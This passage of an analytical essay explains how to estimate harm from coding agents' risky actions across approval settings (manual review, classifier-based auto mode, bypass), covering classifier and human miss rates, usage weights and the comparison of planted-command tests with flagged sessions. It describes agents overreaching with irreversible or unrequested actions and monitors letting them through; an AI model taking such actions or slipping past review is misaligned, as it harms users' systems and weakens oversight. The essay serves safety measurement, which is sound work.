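A developer could check roughly whether risky actions are concentrated under particular approval settings by comparing how often irreversible commands or changes to live systems appear under each one. This wouldn't require identifying every unsafe action. The comparison would measure exposure rather than harm, but it would be much better than assuming that exposure is equal across settings.

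### Settings that nobody has tested

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists six permission modes, and the three groups in the worked example don't fit all of them well. For example, the mode that accepts file edits automatically combines manual review with bypass, and no published experiment gives its let-through share.

An analyst can still set limits on the total, because the share must lie between 0% and 100%. If a tenth of tasks ran in an untested mode and the rest kept the proportions of the 40/35/25 mix, the total would be between 1.14% and 1.34%, a range narrow enough to be useful. If half of all tasks ran in untested modes, the range would be 0.63% to 1.63%, and testing those modes would be more useful than refining the weights.

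A small test leaves some of the same uncertainty. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* warns that a group with few observations can make the whole estimate so unstable that weighting does more harm than good. For example, the classifier's miss rate on real overreach could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, which puts the total for the 40/35/25 mix between 1.25% and 1.40%. In the 10/75/15 mix, where automated review covers more of the work, the range is about twice as wide, from 0.61% to 0.92%.

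One remedy is to merge small groups that behave alike. Merging manual review with bypass would be tolerable for reviewers like the paid testers, who let through close to 100% of actions, but a serious mistake for careful reviewers.

### Weights that go out of date

An estimate can become wrong within weeks if a product's default approval setting changes. Anthropic made auto mode the default for some Claude Code plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that version 2.1.283 extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. If this changed a product's mix from 40/35/25 to 10/75/15, an estimate based on the old weights would be twice as high as it should be.

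The shares of unsafe actions let through can go out of date along with the weights. If the people who stayed on manual review were careful enough to catch half of the unsafe actions, the 10/75/15 mix would give 0.57% instead of 0.64%.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well old usage data predicts a new model's behaviour. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often those replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then repeated the count on real traffic after release. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcome.

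The much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer to the real rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. But among the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. Old rates are therefore a reasonable guide until something important changes, and a new default approval setting is presumably such a change.

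Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. They suggest using the most recent traffic, although changes to the system's instructions complicate that comparison. However, their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than from changes in what users asked. An analyst with limited time should therefore probably check what the harness did in the user's place before refining the weights. The forecasts cover ordinary chat replies, so their errors may differ in size for approvals. In a separate test on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, rerunning the same model with simulated tools gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones.

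### Comparing the prediction with real sessions

In the planted-command experiment, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and automated review let through 11.0%, a ratio of about eight. If tasks under both settings carried the same risk, manual review should allow about eight times as much harm in real use. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, the rates were 6.3% for manual review and 2.4% for automated review, a ratio of only about 2.6. Automated review was safer in both comparisons, but the ratios differ by a factor of about three.

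Several factors could explain the gap. The table shows how large each would have to be to account for all of it by itself, if everything else stayed the same as in the experiment.

| Possible explanation | Size needed to give a ratio of about 2.6 |
|---|---|
| People give the agent riskier work in auto mode | Unsafe attempts three times as common there |
| The classifier misses more of the agent's real mistakes than planted commands | A miss rate of 33% instead of 11% |
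| People are more careful on their own projects | A catch rate of 71% instead of 13.6% |
| Some unsafe actions in auto mode never reach the classifier | About a quarter of them |
| Risky sessions contain several unsafe attempts | About four per session |
| Anthropic's safety systems flag manual sessions more readily | Three times as often per session |

The number of attempts matters because the field comparison counts sessions, not actions. If a session had four independent attempts, at least one would almost certainly get past a reviewer like the testers, and the chance of at least one getting past the classifier would be 37%. The ratio would then be about 2.7 per session, although it would still be eight per action.

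Flagging could narrow the gap. If the safety systems flag sessions because something went wrong, and more goes wrong under manual review, they will flag more manual sessions. The number of harmful sessions and the total then rise together, which hides part of the difference.

None of these explanations has to account for the whole difference. If having something to lose cut people's miss rate to 50%, as in the earlier calculation based on bank customers, and the classifier missed 17% of real mistakes, the ratio would already be 2.9. Both changes are plausible, though neither figure comes from the sessions that Anthropic compared. Errors by the model that graded the sessions could also have narrowed the gap.

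Other factors, such as allow-rules, would widen the gap. These rules let some commands run without a prompt in manual sessions, which should increase harm there and push the ratio above eight. The explanations in the table would then need to have somewhat larger effects than the table suggests.

A discrepancy of this size isn't unusual. The predictions by Williams and colleagues were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and their worst GPT-5.4 prediction was too low by a factor of 21, even though Williams and colleagues used the same measurements before and after release. The planted commands and the flagged sessions involve different people, tasks and definitions of harm, so close agreement between them would have been partly luck.

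A cautious estimate can keep manual review at 86.4% and raise the automated let-through share to 33%, which gives 1.42% for the 40/35/25 mix and 0.97% for the 10/75/15 mix. Moving people to automated review would then reduce harm by about a third instead of half. The flagged sessions can't confirm either total, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged.

### What to publish beside a sandbox rate

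*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark authors publish scores weighted for a few standard kinds of use, and it lists task-level scores and usage weights among the data needed. For approvals, a developer could give one figure for all-manual use, one for all-automated use and one for the product's actual mix. Other organisations will have different mixes, though, so they need the separate parts as well:

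- **What the agent did.** Report how often it went ahead with a risky action, asked first or avoided the risk, with the number of tasks behind each figure. Separate minor damage from serious damage, and actions the user requested from those the agent chose. Say what the harness did when the agent asked a question.
- **What each setting let through.** Give the coverage and the miss rate separately for every setting users can choose, based on the same unsafe actions. Describe where those actions came from and how many were distinct. Include the share of harmless actions that reviewers refused or blocked.
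- **How much people use each setting.** Count tasks if possible, using the setting in force when the agent acted. Give the dates, the product version and the default at the time, and publish new shares whenever the default changes.
- **How the risk differs between settings.** Report how often dangerous choices come up in real use under each one. If that is too hard to measure, give the frequency of irreversible actions and say that it is a substitute.
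- **A prediction that others can check.** State the expected rate of harm before release, along with the method for measuring it. Apply the same method to real sessions a few months later and publish the result, including what share of all sessions the check covered.

A company that requires automated review for every task could use these figures to replace the developer's mix of approval settings with its own. In the worked example, its estimate would be 0.22% instead of 1.27%.

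Developers may consider their usage shares commercially sensitive, but they could round each share to the nearest five percentage points with very little loss of accuracy. In the worked example, an error of 2.5 points in the split between manual and automated review changes the total by only about 0.04 points. Without the shares, readers would have to guess at a factor that can double the estimate.
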